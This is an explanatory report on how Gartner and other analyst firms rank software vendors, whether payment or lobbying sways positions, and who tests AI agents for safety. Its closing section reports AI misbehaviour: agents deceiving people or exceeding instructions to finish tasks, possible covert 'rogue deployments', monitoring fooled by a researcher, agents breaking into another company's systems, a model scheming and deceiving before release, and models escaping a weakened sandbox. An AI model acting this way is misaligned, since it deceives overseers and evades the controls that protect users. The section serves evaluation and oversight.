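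A vendor that suspects bias can complain to Gartner's ombuds office, which is separate from the team that wrote the report but still part of Gartner. The office does not appear to publish how many complaints it receives or how often a complaint changes a position, so outsiders can't tell whether the process catches many mistakes.

The best-known recent complaint came from Rubrik, which sells data backup software. In 2019 it publicly disputed its position in the Magic Quadrant for data centre backup, where it was not among the Leaders. Gartner took the complaint seriously and reviewed every vendor's scores again. Reviewing only Rubrik's scores would have taken less work, but it would have favoured vendors that complain.

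Gartner named Rubrik a Leader in the next edition, in 2020. Gartner may have underrated Rubrik the year before, the fast-growing company may have improved, or its public complaints may have worked. Each explanation fits what happened, so the episode provides little evidence about whether payment improves a position. It does suggest that a ranked vendor with a grievance and some publicity can get a thorough second look. It is less clear whether a small vendor without the staff or audience would get the same treatment.

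### Selling access

Gartner openly sells vendors access to its analysts. Any vendor can brief an analyst for free, but the vendor does most of the talking. Subscribers can also ask questions and hear what the analyst thinks.

Much of the advice matches what the analysts later score. The table lists the advice next to the related Magic Quadrant criteria and the weights Gartner gave them in its source-to-pay ranking.

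| Advice that Gartner sells to vendors | Related criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Which products to back | Offering (product) strategy | High |
| How to bring them to market | Sales strategy | Low |
| How to bring them to market | Marketing strategy | Not rated |
| How to price and package them | Sales execution and pricing | Medium |

A small improvement on one criterion can close the gap between two vendors. In the invented example of two vendors with scores for product, viability and sales, A trailed B by 3.63 to 3.88 when product counted twice as much as each of the others. If advice on pricing raised A's sales score from 3 to 4, A would tie with B without any change to its product.

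Paid advice from an analyst firm probably improves a vendor's position partly by making the vendor better and partly by teaching it what the analyst thinks. If the advice makes a vendor better at selling, the ranking should reflect that. Buyers may also gain, since a vendor that hears from analysts what customers complain about can fix it. But the same firm advises and ranks the vendor, and much of the ranking is a matter of opinion. A vendor that learns what the analyst expects the market to look like in three years can present a plan that matches, and it will then score well for market understanding whether or not the forecast is any good.

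Access also takes up a larger share of a small vendor's revenue. Gartner's average subscription costs $388,000, about 1.6 per cent of the $25 million in revenue that could qualify a coding-agent vendor for the 2026 ranking. A small vendor would probably pay less than the average, but even the full amount would be negligible for Microsoft or Google.

Whether this is pay-to-play is debatable. Gartner would say that it gives no credit for being a client, and that may be true, but a vendor that can't afford the subscription could be at much the same disadvantage as if Gartner did. The bank needs to know whether the advice makes vendors better suppliers or only better at being assessed, and the chart doesn't show which.

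### Favouring large clients

Analysts can tell which vendors are clients even when they are kept apart from the sales team. An analyst knows that a vendor booking calls every month is paying, and gets to know its staff, its plans and its side of any argument. This could lead to a kinder assessment without anybody intending it. The risk of exposure discourages firms from selling positions, but it does little to prevent this bias because there is no deal to expose.

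This pressure should be stronger on smaller firms. A vendor that pays $2 million a year would provide less than 0.04 per cent of Gartner's contract value but 0.7 per cent of Forrester's. Forrester is also shrinking, so each renewal matters more to it. But Forrester publishes its scores and weights to clients, which makes favouritism easier to spot. No public evidence shows that Forrester has favoured large clients more than Gartner has.

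A firm could also favour large vendors for reasons unrelated to their payments. Large vendors do well on Gartner's criteria for finances, sales and regional reach, and they can also afford large subscriptions, so a method that rewards size will make it look as though vendors paid for their positions.

Gartner's coding-agent ranking is one piece of evidence against the idea that the firm protects the biggest companies. AWS and Google have both dropped from Leader to Challenger since 2024, while Cursor, a much smaller company, is a Leader. But what each company pays Gartner is not public, Anthropic and OpenAI also have plenty of money to spend, and Microsoft's GitHub kept its place.

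### Two lawsuits

Two vendors have taken their complaints about a Magic Quadrant to court, and both lost.

ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, sued Gartner in a federal court in California in 2009 for defamation, trade libel and false advertising, among other things. Gartner had placed ZL among the Niche Players for several years, while Symantec, a far larger company, was a Leader. ZL argued that its product was better than Symantec's and that Gartner gave too much weight to sales and marketing, which favoured large vendors over small ones with superior technology. Payment might have made this bias worse, but ZL's case was mainly about size and did not depend on payment.

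The judge dismissed ZL's case, ruling that Gartner's rankings were opinions that nobody could prove true or false, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2011. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a valid claim. ZL therefore lost without a trial on whether Gartner's weights were fair or its scores honest.

NetScout alleged pay-to-play outright and sued Gartner for defamation and under Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. This time the parties exchanged evidence before the court ruled, so the analysts' emails about changing the weights became public. The trial court ruled for Gartner without a trial, and the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the decision.

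ZL's defeat provides almost no evidence about bias. NetScout's provides somewhat more, because its lawyers had a strong motive to find a link between payments and positions and had the chance to ask Gartner for documents. They found that an analyst had adjusted weights after seeing the positions, but they did not produce enough evidence to support the claim that money was the reason. This is evidence against the outright sale of positions, at least in that ranking. It is much weaker evidence about whether familiarity or access affects positions, since those leave few traces in emails.

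Both courts treated the rankings as opinion. Gartner sometimes seems to benefit from presenting its work as both objective and opinion. It tells investors that it provides "actionable, objective business and technology insights", and it told the courts that its rankings are opinions. These claims need not contradict each other, although ZL's managers thought they did, because "objective" can mean impartial, and an opinion can be impartial, like that of an honest judge in a cookery competition.

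But the rulings don't settle whether Gartner is impartial. A defamation claim requires a statement that can be proved false, and "NetScout is a Challenger" can't be, whatever the analyst's reasons for writing it. Similarly, if a critic praised a friend's restaurant, a rival restaurant would lose a defamation suit over the review, though readers would be right to feel cheated. So a bank's lawyer who reads that the courts have sided with Gartner twice should conclude only that vendors will find it hard to sue over a position.

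A buyer might have a better case than a vendor. If an analyst firm took money for positions while advertising its independence, it would have made a provably false statement about its own service. NetScout's unfair trade practices claim came closest to this, but NetScout lacked the necessary evidence of the payments' effect. No buyer appears to have brought such a case.

### What former analysts say

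Former analysts know how the process works and no longer rely on the firm for a salary. Several have publicly criticised the Magic Quadrant. Amrit Williams objected to the lack of testing and Keith Andes to how buyers read the chart, but these criticisms could both be true even if no vendor had bought its position.

Richard Stiennon, another former Gartner analyst, defends the process, but his book *UP and to the RIGHT* (2012) teaches vendors how to influence analysts, which will not entirely reassure buyers. The book assumes that vendors improve their positions through long, well-planned contact with analysts, which would be unnecessary if vendors could simply buy a better position. Together, these accounts fit a system that sells access and involves a lot of judgement better than one that sells positions.

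The apparent lack of any well-documented account of Gartner selling a Magic Quadrant position is also some evidence that it doesn't routinely do so. Gartner has employed thousands of analysts since it introduced the Magic Quadrant, and many have left to join vendors or competitors. If selling positions were normal, at least a few of them would probably have described a particular sale. Confidentiality agreements might explain part of their silence, but they have not stopped former analysts from criticising the firm in other ways.

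Former analysts have interests of their own. Some sell vendors advice on dealing with analysts, and they profit if vendors believe that skilful contact works. Others now work for companies on the charts. An analyst who denies being influenced may also be sincere but wrong, because people are bad at noticing how much they favour those they know well. Former analysts' testimony is therefore more useful on explicit deals, which they would remember, than on unconscious favour.

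### Why clients would rank higher in any case

No published study appears to have compared what vendors pay Gartner, Forrester or IDC with the positions they get. Such a study would probably find that clients rank higher. This would not prove that payment improves a position, though critics would probably say it did. If large vendors are more likely both to be clients and to be Leaders, clients would rank higher on average even if payment had no effect.

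| | Vendors | Leaders | Share who are Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, client | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Large, not a client | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Small, client | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Small, not a client | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All clients | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| All non-clients | 50 | 9 | 18% |

Clients are more than twice as likely as non-clients to be Leaders, but this difference disappears among vendors of the same size. Real vendors also differ in quality, growth and ambition, which could affect both payments and positions.

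A high position can also lead a vendor to spend more with the analyst firm. A new Leader has good reason to buy reprints and take a larger stand at the next Gartner conference. A researcher who added up each vendor's spending for the year would include this money and find that Leaders spend more, even if no payment had ever affected a score. A test of whether payment improves a position should count only payments made before the analysts began scoring.

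Even if payment helped a good deal, some Leaders would pay nothing and some paying clients would rank badly, because payment would be only one influence among many. Defenders of the firms can point to such cases, but the cases don't show that payment has no effect. In the invented market, suppose that being a client raised a large vendor's chance of becoming a Leader from 50 to 65 per cent. Five large non-clients would still be Leaders, and 14 large clients would not.

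### Data that would settle it

A better study would follow the same vendors over time to see whether their positions improve after they start paying or worsen after they stop. This would control for differences between vendors that stay constant, such as being part of a large company. However, a vendor might sign up because it is growing fast, in which case its position would have improved anyway. The best evidence would come from vendors that stopped paying for reasons unrelated to their prospects in that market, such as being bought by a company that already had a subscription.

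Another approach would use the fact that several firms rank the same vendors. For each vendor, a researcher could compare

Gartner score − Forrester score

with

spending with Gartner − spending with Forrester.

Comparing the same vendor's rankings at two firms largely controls for its strength, because a strong vendor should do well with both. If vendors consistently ranked higher with whichever firm they paid more, the likely reason would be payment or the access that comes with it. The scores would have to be put on a common scale, and because the two firms' criteria differ, the comparison would work better across many markets than in one.

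Comparing types of spending could show whether payment improves a vendor's position through access to analysts or through favouritism. A vendor's human resources and legal departments can also buy Gartner's research, which adds to Gartner's sales but gives the vendor no extra conversations with the analysts who rank its software. If positions improved with this kind of spending, the likely explanation would be favouritism toward large clients. If they improved only with the number of calls to the relevant analysts, access would be the better explanation.

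Any of these studies would need many rankings. Suppose clients had a 40 per cent chance of being Leaders and otherwise similar non-clients had a 30 per cent chance. A researcher would need about 350 vendors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That is nearly 60 charts the size of the coding-agent ranking, and more in practice, because the same vendors appear on many charts. A journalist would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing clients and non-clients on a single Magic Quadrant.

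Gartner has the contracts, call records, scores and earlier drafts needed to test whether payment improves a position. It could let an outside auditor analyse them in confidence and publish the result without revealing what any vendor paid. KPMG already audits Gartner's accounts each year, but not its rankings. An audit of the rankings would cost little for a company with $6.5 billion in revenue. A clean result would help Gartner considerably, since suspicion of pay-to-play hurts its business whether or not it is justified. Gartner may reasonably fear that even a small effect would produce terrible headlines, and that vendors would object to an outsider seeing their contracts.

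An easier step would be to mark on each chart which vendors were clients when the analysts scored them. This would help the bank little in choosing a coding agent, because if eleven of the twelve vendors were clients, the mark would hardly distinguish between them. But if Gartner did it for every chart, outsiders could compare clients with non-clients across hundreds of vendors within a year, instead of relying on anecdotes.

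## How vendors influence rankings without paying for a position

A vendor can also move up a chart by changing what an analyst thinks of its product or the market the chart covers. Large vendors employ analyst relations staff to do this, and some also hire specialist agencies. *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these staff and agencies work.

The analyst firms at first declined to let the researchers watch their briefings with vendors, so Pollock introduced himself at the Christmas event of the IIAR, the professional association for analyst relations staff. Its members were glad to talk. The researchers spent about 800 hours at the association's events between 2009 and 2019. By 2024 they had done more than 140 interviews, including 44 with analyst relations staff at vendors and more than 26 with current and former Gartner analysts. The book's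 *Appendix Research Design and Methods* lists this evidence, along with the association's private archive of webinars, slides and minutes.

Pollock later won a seat on the association's board and helped to run its awards for analysts. This got him into private meetings, but it may also have inclined him to see the field as its practitioners do. They earn their living by influencing analysts, so they have a reason to say that it works. Pollock and Williams also conceal the vendors' names, so nobody else can check the stories with the analysts concerned. Their account of the tactics, which first appeared in *Ranking Strategy* (Pollock, D'Adderio and Kornberger, 2021), is good evidence of what vendors try but weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

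### Getting to know the analyst

An analyst relations specialist first finds out which analyst leads a ranking. The lead analyst changes regularly, according to Influencer Relations' *Not-so-Magic Quadrant*, which is one reason vendors have to keep doing this work. The specialist then tries to learn what the analyst assumes about the market, how the scoring works and what the analyst thinks of the vendor, sometimes over a meal or a drink. One internal document the researchers read warns that building credibility with an analyst firm can take years.

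One specialist said that he agrees whenever an analyst asks for a briefing on a new subject, even if he may lack the information. He then asks why she wants it and when she plans to publish. Her answers may reveal that a ranking is planned well before the firm announces it. Gartner says that its vendor clients do not learn of its plans before other vendors do. Even if that is true, a vendor that has talked to the analyst all year may have a head start, because it may be able to guess most of the criteria.

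Even a large vendor cannot put this much work into every ranking. In *Conforming or transforming*, Pollock, D'Adderio and colleagues (2018) studied vendors that face several rankings at once. According to a summary by the Analyst Observatory (2024), a research group at the University of Edinburgh, these vendors identify which analysts have the most influence and choose which rankings to prioritize.

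### The off-season

Practitioners use the term "off-season" for the months between the publication of one edition and the start of work on the next. During this time a vendor can still argue about what the analysts' questions should be, but once the questionnaire goes out, it can do little more than answer it well. One agency told a webinar audience that the off-season is the best time to change an analyst's criteria, weights and opinion of a vendor.

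In the example of the invented vendors A and B, if A's staff persuaded the analyst to raise the weight for product from two to four, A would pass B with no change in either vendor's scores. Weights can also change later, as they did in the NetScout case, but by then a vendor has little chance to argue about them.

Coding agents have a short off-season. If Gartner again stops counting new product features about two and a half months before publication, the cut-off for the January edition fell in early November, and the off-season lasted at most five and a half months. A vendor that starts arguing about the criteria in December is probably too late to influence the January edition.

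### Tactics against rivals

Vendors watch their competitors' positions in a ranking as closely as their own, because buyers compare them. Pollock and Williams describe four kinds of tactic.

A vendor that wants to overtake a rival may give the analyst unflattering information about it. One analyst described briefings in which vendors called their competitors' products rubbish and told him about a customer who had just thrown one out. A vendor can also argue for a new criterion that its rival will fail. After a competitor did this, one specialist's employer dropped from the top section of a chart, although its product had not changed. Specialists also check whether a rival has bought reprints, which they take as a sign of how hard it is working on its position.

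A vendor that cannot overtake a rival can try to get the analyst firm to retire the chart the rival leads. This is uncommon because it takes detailed knowledge of how the firm works.

A vendor can also try to "own" a market by persuading an analyst firm to create a category around what the vendor already sells. One specialist did this for web services, which let programs exchange data over a network. He knew the analysts would want to see enough revenue and enough competing vendors before drawing a chart, so he gave them evidence of both. Such a campaign can take one or two years and needs serious support from the vendor's executives.

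The remaining tactic is to encourage the analyst firm to split a market, or to take advantage when it does. Pollock and Williams saw one ranking for security software turn into eight overnight. A vendor that did eight things adequately, and two or three of them very well, had looked strong on the single chart. Its weaknesses showed on the new charts, and competitors' sales staff could point them out to customers. A split by region can also hurt a vendor, since a French or Japanese company among the world's largest may have too little business in North America to appear on that region's chart.

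Some of these tactics help buyers. A bank that needs a firewall learns more from a chart of firewalls than from a chart of all security software, whatever the vendor's motives for requesting the narrower chart. Criticism from rivals can also be true, and rivals have a strong incentive to find faults that the vendor would prefer to hide.

### How two rankings became one

One specialist's employer sold two kinds of product, which an analyst firm ranked on separate charts. The company was consistently a leader on one chart but stayed in the bottom section of the other, despite heavy spending on research and development. The specialist decided the company did not have "a snowball's chance in hell" of catching the vendors at the top.

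He therefore tried to change what the firm ranked. He collected evidence that vendors had begun to sell the two kinds of product together, and argued that separate rankings no longer fitted the market. The firm published the separate rankings for the last time in 2015 and launched a single ranking of combined products in 2016. By his account, his employer was the clear leader on it for the three years that followed.

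Some invented scores show how a merger can do this. Vendors C and D sell both products, while E sells only the second.

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Vendor D | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Vendor E | Not sold | 4.8 | Not ranked |

C comes first on the merged chart despite having the worst version of product 2, while E, which has the best version, does not appear. The old chart would have been much more useful to a buyer who wanted only product 2.

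The specialist told this story in an email and credits himself with the change. Pollock and Williams do not give the analyst's version. The market may well have been moving towards combined products. If so, the firm might have merged the rankings without his help, and his evidence would have sped up the change or only confirmed a decision the analyst had already made. But he clearly understood that he could do more for his employer by changing what the chart covered than by improving the company's second product.

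Retiring a ranking can also harm a product inside the company that makes it. Some large vendors use their ranking positions as an internal measure of performance, and one specialist said that managers may start to treat an unranked product as a mature business to draw cash from. Vendors sometimes retire the product too.

The same incentives exist for coding agents, since Gartner's current market leaves out tools that mainly review code. A vendor with a broad range of development tools has a reason to ask for a chart that covers all of them, while one that sells only an excellent coding agent has a reason to keep the market narrow.

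### How many vendors fit on a chart

Analysts merge and split markets partly in response to vendors' arguments and partly to keep their charts readable. They told the Edinburgh researchers that a Magic Quadrant works best with about 15 to 25 vendors, a Forrester Wave with 10 to 12 and an IDC MarketScape with 10 to 15. One analyst said a chart with two hundred vendors would be unreadable.

According to Pollock (2016), in *The "Prosthetic" Markets of the Digital Economy*, Gartner tried to chart social software, which includes tools that help colleagues share information. The chart looked too cluttered, so the analysts split the market into three and got three attractive charts. Two of the new markets became established, and Gartner retired the third. Pollock calls such categories prosthetic markets because they compensate for a limit of the chart instead of following from a clear difference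 between products. Pollock and D'Adderio (2012), in *Give Me a Two-by-Two Matrix and I Will Create the Market*, argue that a ranking's format can sometimes shape a market as much as the calculation behind it.

An analyst who worked on Forrester's Wave had a similar problem with a category of more than 15 vendors. He tried to separate products for small and medium-sized companies from products for large ones, but some vendors wanted to be in only one group. He then tried to admit only vendors that took part in both. This rule could have excluded a vendor no matter how well it served small companies.

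Splitting a market into more categories can greatly increase the number of Leaders. In customer relationship management software, Gartner's analysts tracked about 300 vendors, so a chart of 25 would have shown one in twelve. They began with a single category for complete suites but dropped it because most clients who called wanted one specialised application, such as software for running marketing campaigns. The analysts replaced it with 16 Magic Quadrants and followed 48 smaller markets internally. If each chart had four Leaders, the change increased the number of Leader places from four to 64, making the label much less informative to a buyer who doesn't know which chart it refers to.

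Analysts also want the vendors on a chart to spread out, and they choose criteria partly for this purpose. One analyst told the researchers that a measurement would be fairly poor if it left every vendor in the middle. Another said Forrester's analysts liked the dots to form a torpedo or rugby ball. A wide gap between two vendors therefore shows that they differ on the chosen criteria, but it may exaggerate how much they differ in general.

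The coding-agent chart has only twelve vendors, so it has room for more. But Gartner estimated that about 130 vendors were selling real AI agents in 2025, and at 25 to a chart they would need at least six charts. Agents that write code and agents that answer customers differ enough to justify separate rankings anyway, but the limited space on a chart gives analysts another reason to divide the field, and gives vendors a reason to propose where the divisions should go.

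### Who decides what counts as a market

*Figuring out IT markets*, by Pollock and colleagues, attributes the constant change in categories mainly to the analyst firms' clients. An analyst names a new field, assigns vendors to it, chooses criteria that separate them and eventually draws a chart. If clients stop asking about the field, the firm may move it to a list it follows only internally. Gartner stopped ranking desktop productivity software after Microsoft had beaten nearly everyone else, because clients had no reason to call about a market with only a handful of vendors left.

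Pontikes and Kim (2017), in *Strategic Categorization*, studied software companies and Gartner, and found that companies move into neighbouring categories when competition increases. Gartner reports on categories that are large or attract investment, and stops reporting on those with fuzzy boundaries. They conclude that vendors may have more influence over the creation of categories than earlier research recognised.

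These findings are fairly consistent because they concern different stages. Vendors can invent a label, analysts can decide whether it deserves a chart, and clients can keep it in use by asking about it. Vendors also have some influence at the later stages, since their marketing affects what clients ask about. The Edinburgh group interviewed analysts, who may prefer to describe themselves as serving clients, while Pontikes and Kim looked for patterns among many companies. Looking for patterns is better for measuring influence but reveals less about the conversations that produced it.

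In Influencer Relations' *Understanding how analysts' categories shift*, Duncan Chapple says that Pontikes sees Gartner as borrowing vendors' terms, but he objects that analysts also create their own categories. He adds that individual analysts influence categories too. When French Caldwell retired from Gartner, the Magic Quadrant he oversaw fragmented, which suggests that his personal authority had held it together.

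Categories can be short-lived. In 2000 Gartner declared enterprise resource planning, its own term for software that runs a company's main operations, dead. It introduced a successor, ERP II, and withdrew it a few months later. Pollock and Williams cite Pontikes and Kim for the finding that many Magic Quadrants last as little as 24 months before Gartner withdraws or changes them. Chapple reports an earlier version of the result, in which most lasted less than a year, and finds it hard to imagine. Lifespans are hard to measure partly because it can be unclear when a chart has ended. A strict count would treat Gartner's ranking of AI code assistants as finished after 2025, though its ranking of coding agents clearly continues it.

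Rory Duncan, drawing on his experience at IDC, told an Edinburgh forum that categories have changed faster since the pandemic because analysts are under pressure to find the next one (Analyst Observatory, 2024). This is one person's impression, but Gartner's schedule for agents is consistent with it.

### Why new markets are the easiest to influence

An analyst told the Edinburgh researchers that the interesting time is the first year or two, when a market is in flux. After two or three years, both sides understand the market, and the analyst makes only small changes to the criteria and weights each year. Analyst relations specialists conclude that analysts who have not yet settled on criteria are much easier to persuade, though they may not want to discuss them.

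Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to every conversation about what a market should include. One vendor's argument makes up a fifth of her view after five conversations and a hundredth after 100. If she then changes the criteria only slightly each year, a vendor that spoke to her early keeps some of its advantage for as long as the category lasts.

In 2026 Gartner entered many markets at this stage. Its July schedule lists at least eight rankings of AI software with no earlier edition, including those for AI gateways and enterprise AI search. Gartner also planned to update its ranking of platforms for building AI applications after less than six months. Buyers will use the lighter charts too, since Gartner's *Navigate Emerging Technology Markets With Confidence* recommends the Emerging Market Quadrant for assessing shortlists for near-term purchases.

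Gartner's shorter questionnaires save vendors a lot of work, but Rockhold points out that a vendor's relationships with analysts and customers matter more when the questionnaire matters less. He advises vendors to center their strategy on briefings and expects their efforts to become continuous. Vendors have little time to pause when Gartner updates a chart every eight weeks. Frequent updates also let an analyst who accepted a vendor's bad argument correct the mistake sooner.

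The criteria that matter most to a cautious buyer of agents are still open to argument. A vendor whose agent has approval gates and detailed logs would want Gartner to weight those features heavily. It would have less reason to ask Gartner to measure how often its agent does something harmful, because the result might embarrass it. No public evidence shows that vendors have lobbied Gartner on this point, and Gartner has good reasons of its own to rate controls. Still, a criterion that no vendor benefits from proposing will have to come from clients or analysts.

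### Why analysts want the contact

Analysts have a good defence of these relationships, since they could not do their job without them. Most of what vendors know about their upcoming releases and unsolved technical problems is not public. Analysts told the Edinburgh researchers that regular contact helped them interpret fast-moving markets and improved their advice to clients. Some complained of too little contact because analyst relations staff kept them away from the executives they wanted to meet.

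Analysts know that vendors try to influence them. "We are aware that we are being manipulated to some degree," one said. An analyst who hears five vendors describe one another's weaknesses can compare the stories and ask customers which are true. Gartner says its experts deal with vendors through two separate channels, one for evaluative research and one for strategic advice. The separation probably prevents the crudest lobbying during an evaluation, but a persuasive conversation about where the market is heading can still influence an analyst. Perhaps it should, because the vendor may have been right.

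Analysts can weigh competing vendors' claims against each other, but this works less well when one of the vendors does not take part.

### Vendors without analyst relations staff

The IIAR represents about 60 of the world's largest technology vendors. A start-up with 20 employees is unlikely to have anyone tracking which analyst will lead next year's ranking. It may first hear of the criteria when the questionnaire arrives, after better-prepared competitors have spent the time between rankings discussing them. It may also never find out that a rival criticised its product in a briefing.

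A vendor can brief analysts without paying. *In sports as much as in analyst relations*, the BaaS Company's advice for vendors, says that a vendor with no research contract must rely on briefings, which are in limited supply, and may take longer to succeed. Paying for access helps, but a subscription is of little use to a company with nobody free to call the analysts.

Intellyx's *How Innovative Software Vendors can Resolve the Market Categorization Paradox* (2024) describes the choice small vendors with unusual products face between joining a crowded category as a minor competitor and starting a new one. A new category needs competitors and customers, so one vendor cannot create it alone. A large company can spend two years persuading analysts that the new market exists, but a start-up may run out of money before then.

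Some of Gartner's changes help small vendors and others hurt them. Influencer Relations reports that Gartner stopped asking vendors for reference customers in April 2021. This takes away an advantage from vendors that were good at choosing and preparing references, but it also means a small vendor can no longer make its case through a few delighted customers. Gartner is introducing a Start-Up Market Quadrant for young companies with one or two strong capabilities, so that it does not have to compare them with established vendors. A split in an older market can also let small vendors in, and analysts say they are more open to new ideas when they have to rethink a category.

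An open-source agent, whose code anyone may use and change for free, is in an even weaker position if no company sells it. It has no revenue or paying customers, so it could not have met Gartner's threshold for coding agents, and it probably has nobody to brief an analyst. An open model can reach the chart inside a commercial product, as Kimi does in Alibaba's Qoder, but the product's vendor gets the position. No one has a commercial reason to tell analysts that buyers should value being able to inspect an agent's code or keep using it after its maker closes. A bank that cares about these things should ask its analyst which products the ranking left out, and let its programmers nominate tools not on the chart.

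## Who tests AI agents for safety, and who pays them

Organisations outside the analyst firms, including a British government institute, non-profit research groups, companies that run public leaderboards, auditors and insurers, measure how AI agents behave or certify the companies that sell them. Third-party safety evaluation means that someone other than the developer tests an AI system for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. A bank that wants to know how often a coding agent oversteps its instructions would learn more from this work than from a vendor ranking, but it would first have to find out who paid for each test, who gave the testers access and who could have stopped them from publishing.

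### A government institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. In its first two years, the institute studied more than 30 of the most capable systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists its subjects, including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. Most of these concern dangers to the public. A bank would find much more information on whether a model can break into a network than on whether a particular coding product deletes files.

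Taxpayers fund the institute, so no developer can cut its funding, but developers decide whether to submit their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. By early December the institute had published a result for a pre-release version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. On 3 December a minister told the House of Commons that the institute still tests the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). These reports are compatible because testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse one test and agree to the next. The institute does not appear to have published its terms of access, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may object to a result.

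### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether they could escape their developers' control. For a report published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anybody's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

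More importantly for the bank, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. It based this partly on incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, which no customer could have collected. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. A real agent would have had a harder time, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once.

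METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. It also refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct, according to its donation page. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, listed in its *Updates*.

Evaluators funded by philanthropy may still depend on the AI industry's fortunes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, discusses Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A fall in AI share prices could therefore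 shrink evaluators' budgets. This is a weaker pressure than a direct fee because no developer could use it to punish one evaluator, but it could affect all evaluators at once.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

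The point about authority is hard to answer. The worry about friendships is reasonable too, but METR has publicly criticised its hosts. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its risks from automated AI research were low, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected to the small sample in a staff survey Anthropic relied on.

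Anthropic changed evaluators' terms of access during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions. Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto publication, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), published on a Japanese news site.

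Anthropic also said that evaluators should understand how tests go wrong and should not own shares in or depend on the company they assess. METR fits this description fairly well. Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, fits it less well because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 and funded at first mainly by grants, specialises in testing AI systems for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Developers invite it to test models before release, and its findings often appear in the developer's system card. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates. This reflects well on both organisations, but the developer still decides what goes into a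 system card.

### Leaderboards and commercial testers

LMArena, which began as a university project at Berkeley and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, ranks models by popularity. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, using a formula much like the one for ranking chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

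A model that leads another by 100 points in the ranking should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them. The company that runs the ranking also compares models on building web applications, which is closer to what a coding agent does. Voters choose what they like, but they rarely know whether the code is secure. Investors put $100 million into the company in 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, and it sells evaluation services to the AI developers it ranks.

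Artificial Analysis runs standard tests of ability, speed and price on models that anyone can buy. It earns its money from subscriptions and private benchmarking for companies, and its founders say that nobody can pay for a place on the public site. The firm also buys access under other names so that providers can't give it better service than ordinary customers get. This cheap, sensible safeguard would work for agents too. Most of the firm's tests measure performance, but one that touches on honesty measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the information to answer.

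### Certificates and insurance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. The organisation pays an accredited auditor, who issues a three-year certificate and checks again each year. The standard doesn't limit how often an agent may misbehave. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Two of its Mythos models later reached outside a weakened sandbox at very different rates, and the standard would have allowed either rate.

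AIUC-1 is closer to what the bank wants because it applies to a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, created the standard to support insurance for agents. An outside auditor checks the vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, follows malicious instructions or gives harmful answers. The certificate lasts a year, but to keep it the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, which suits products whose models change several times a year.

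The vendor pays for the audit, so the auditor has a familiar conflict of interest. Insurance may reduce this conflict somewhat, since an insurer that certifies an unsafe agent may have to pay for the damage. How much this helps depends on the size of the policies and on who bears the losses. Insurers also have very few past claims involving agents to use in setting prices.

### What vendors disclose

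The AI Agent Index records what developers publish about their agents and does no testing of its own. A group of academics compiles it, and developers can comment on their entries but cannot block them. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, was led by Leon Staufer, appeared in February 2026 and covers 30 prominent agents. The group found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

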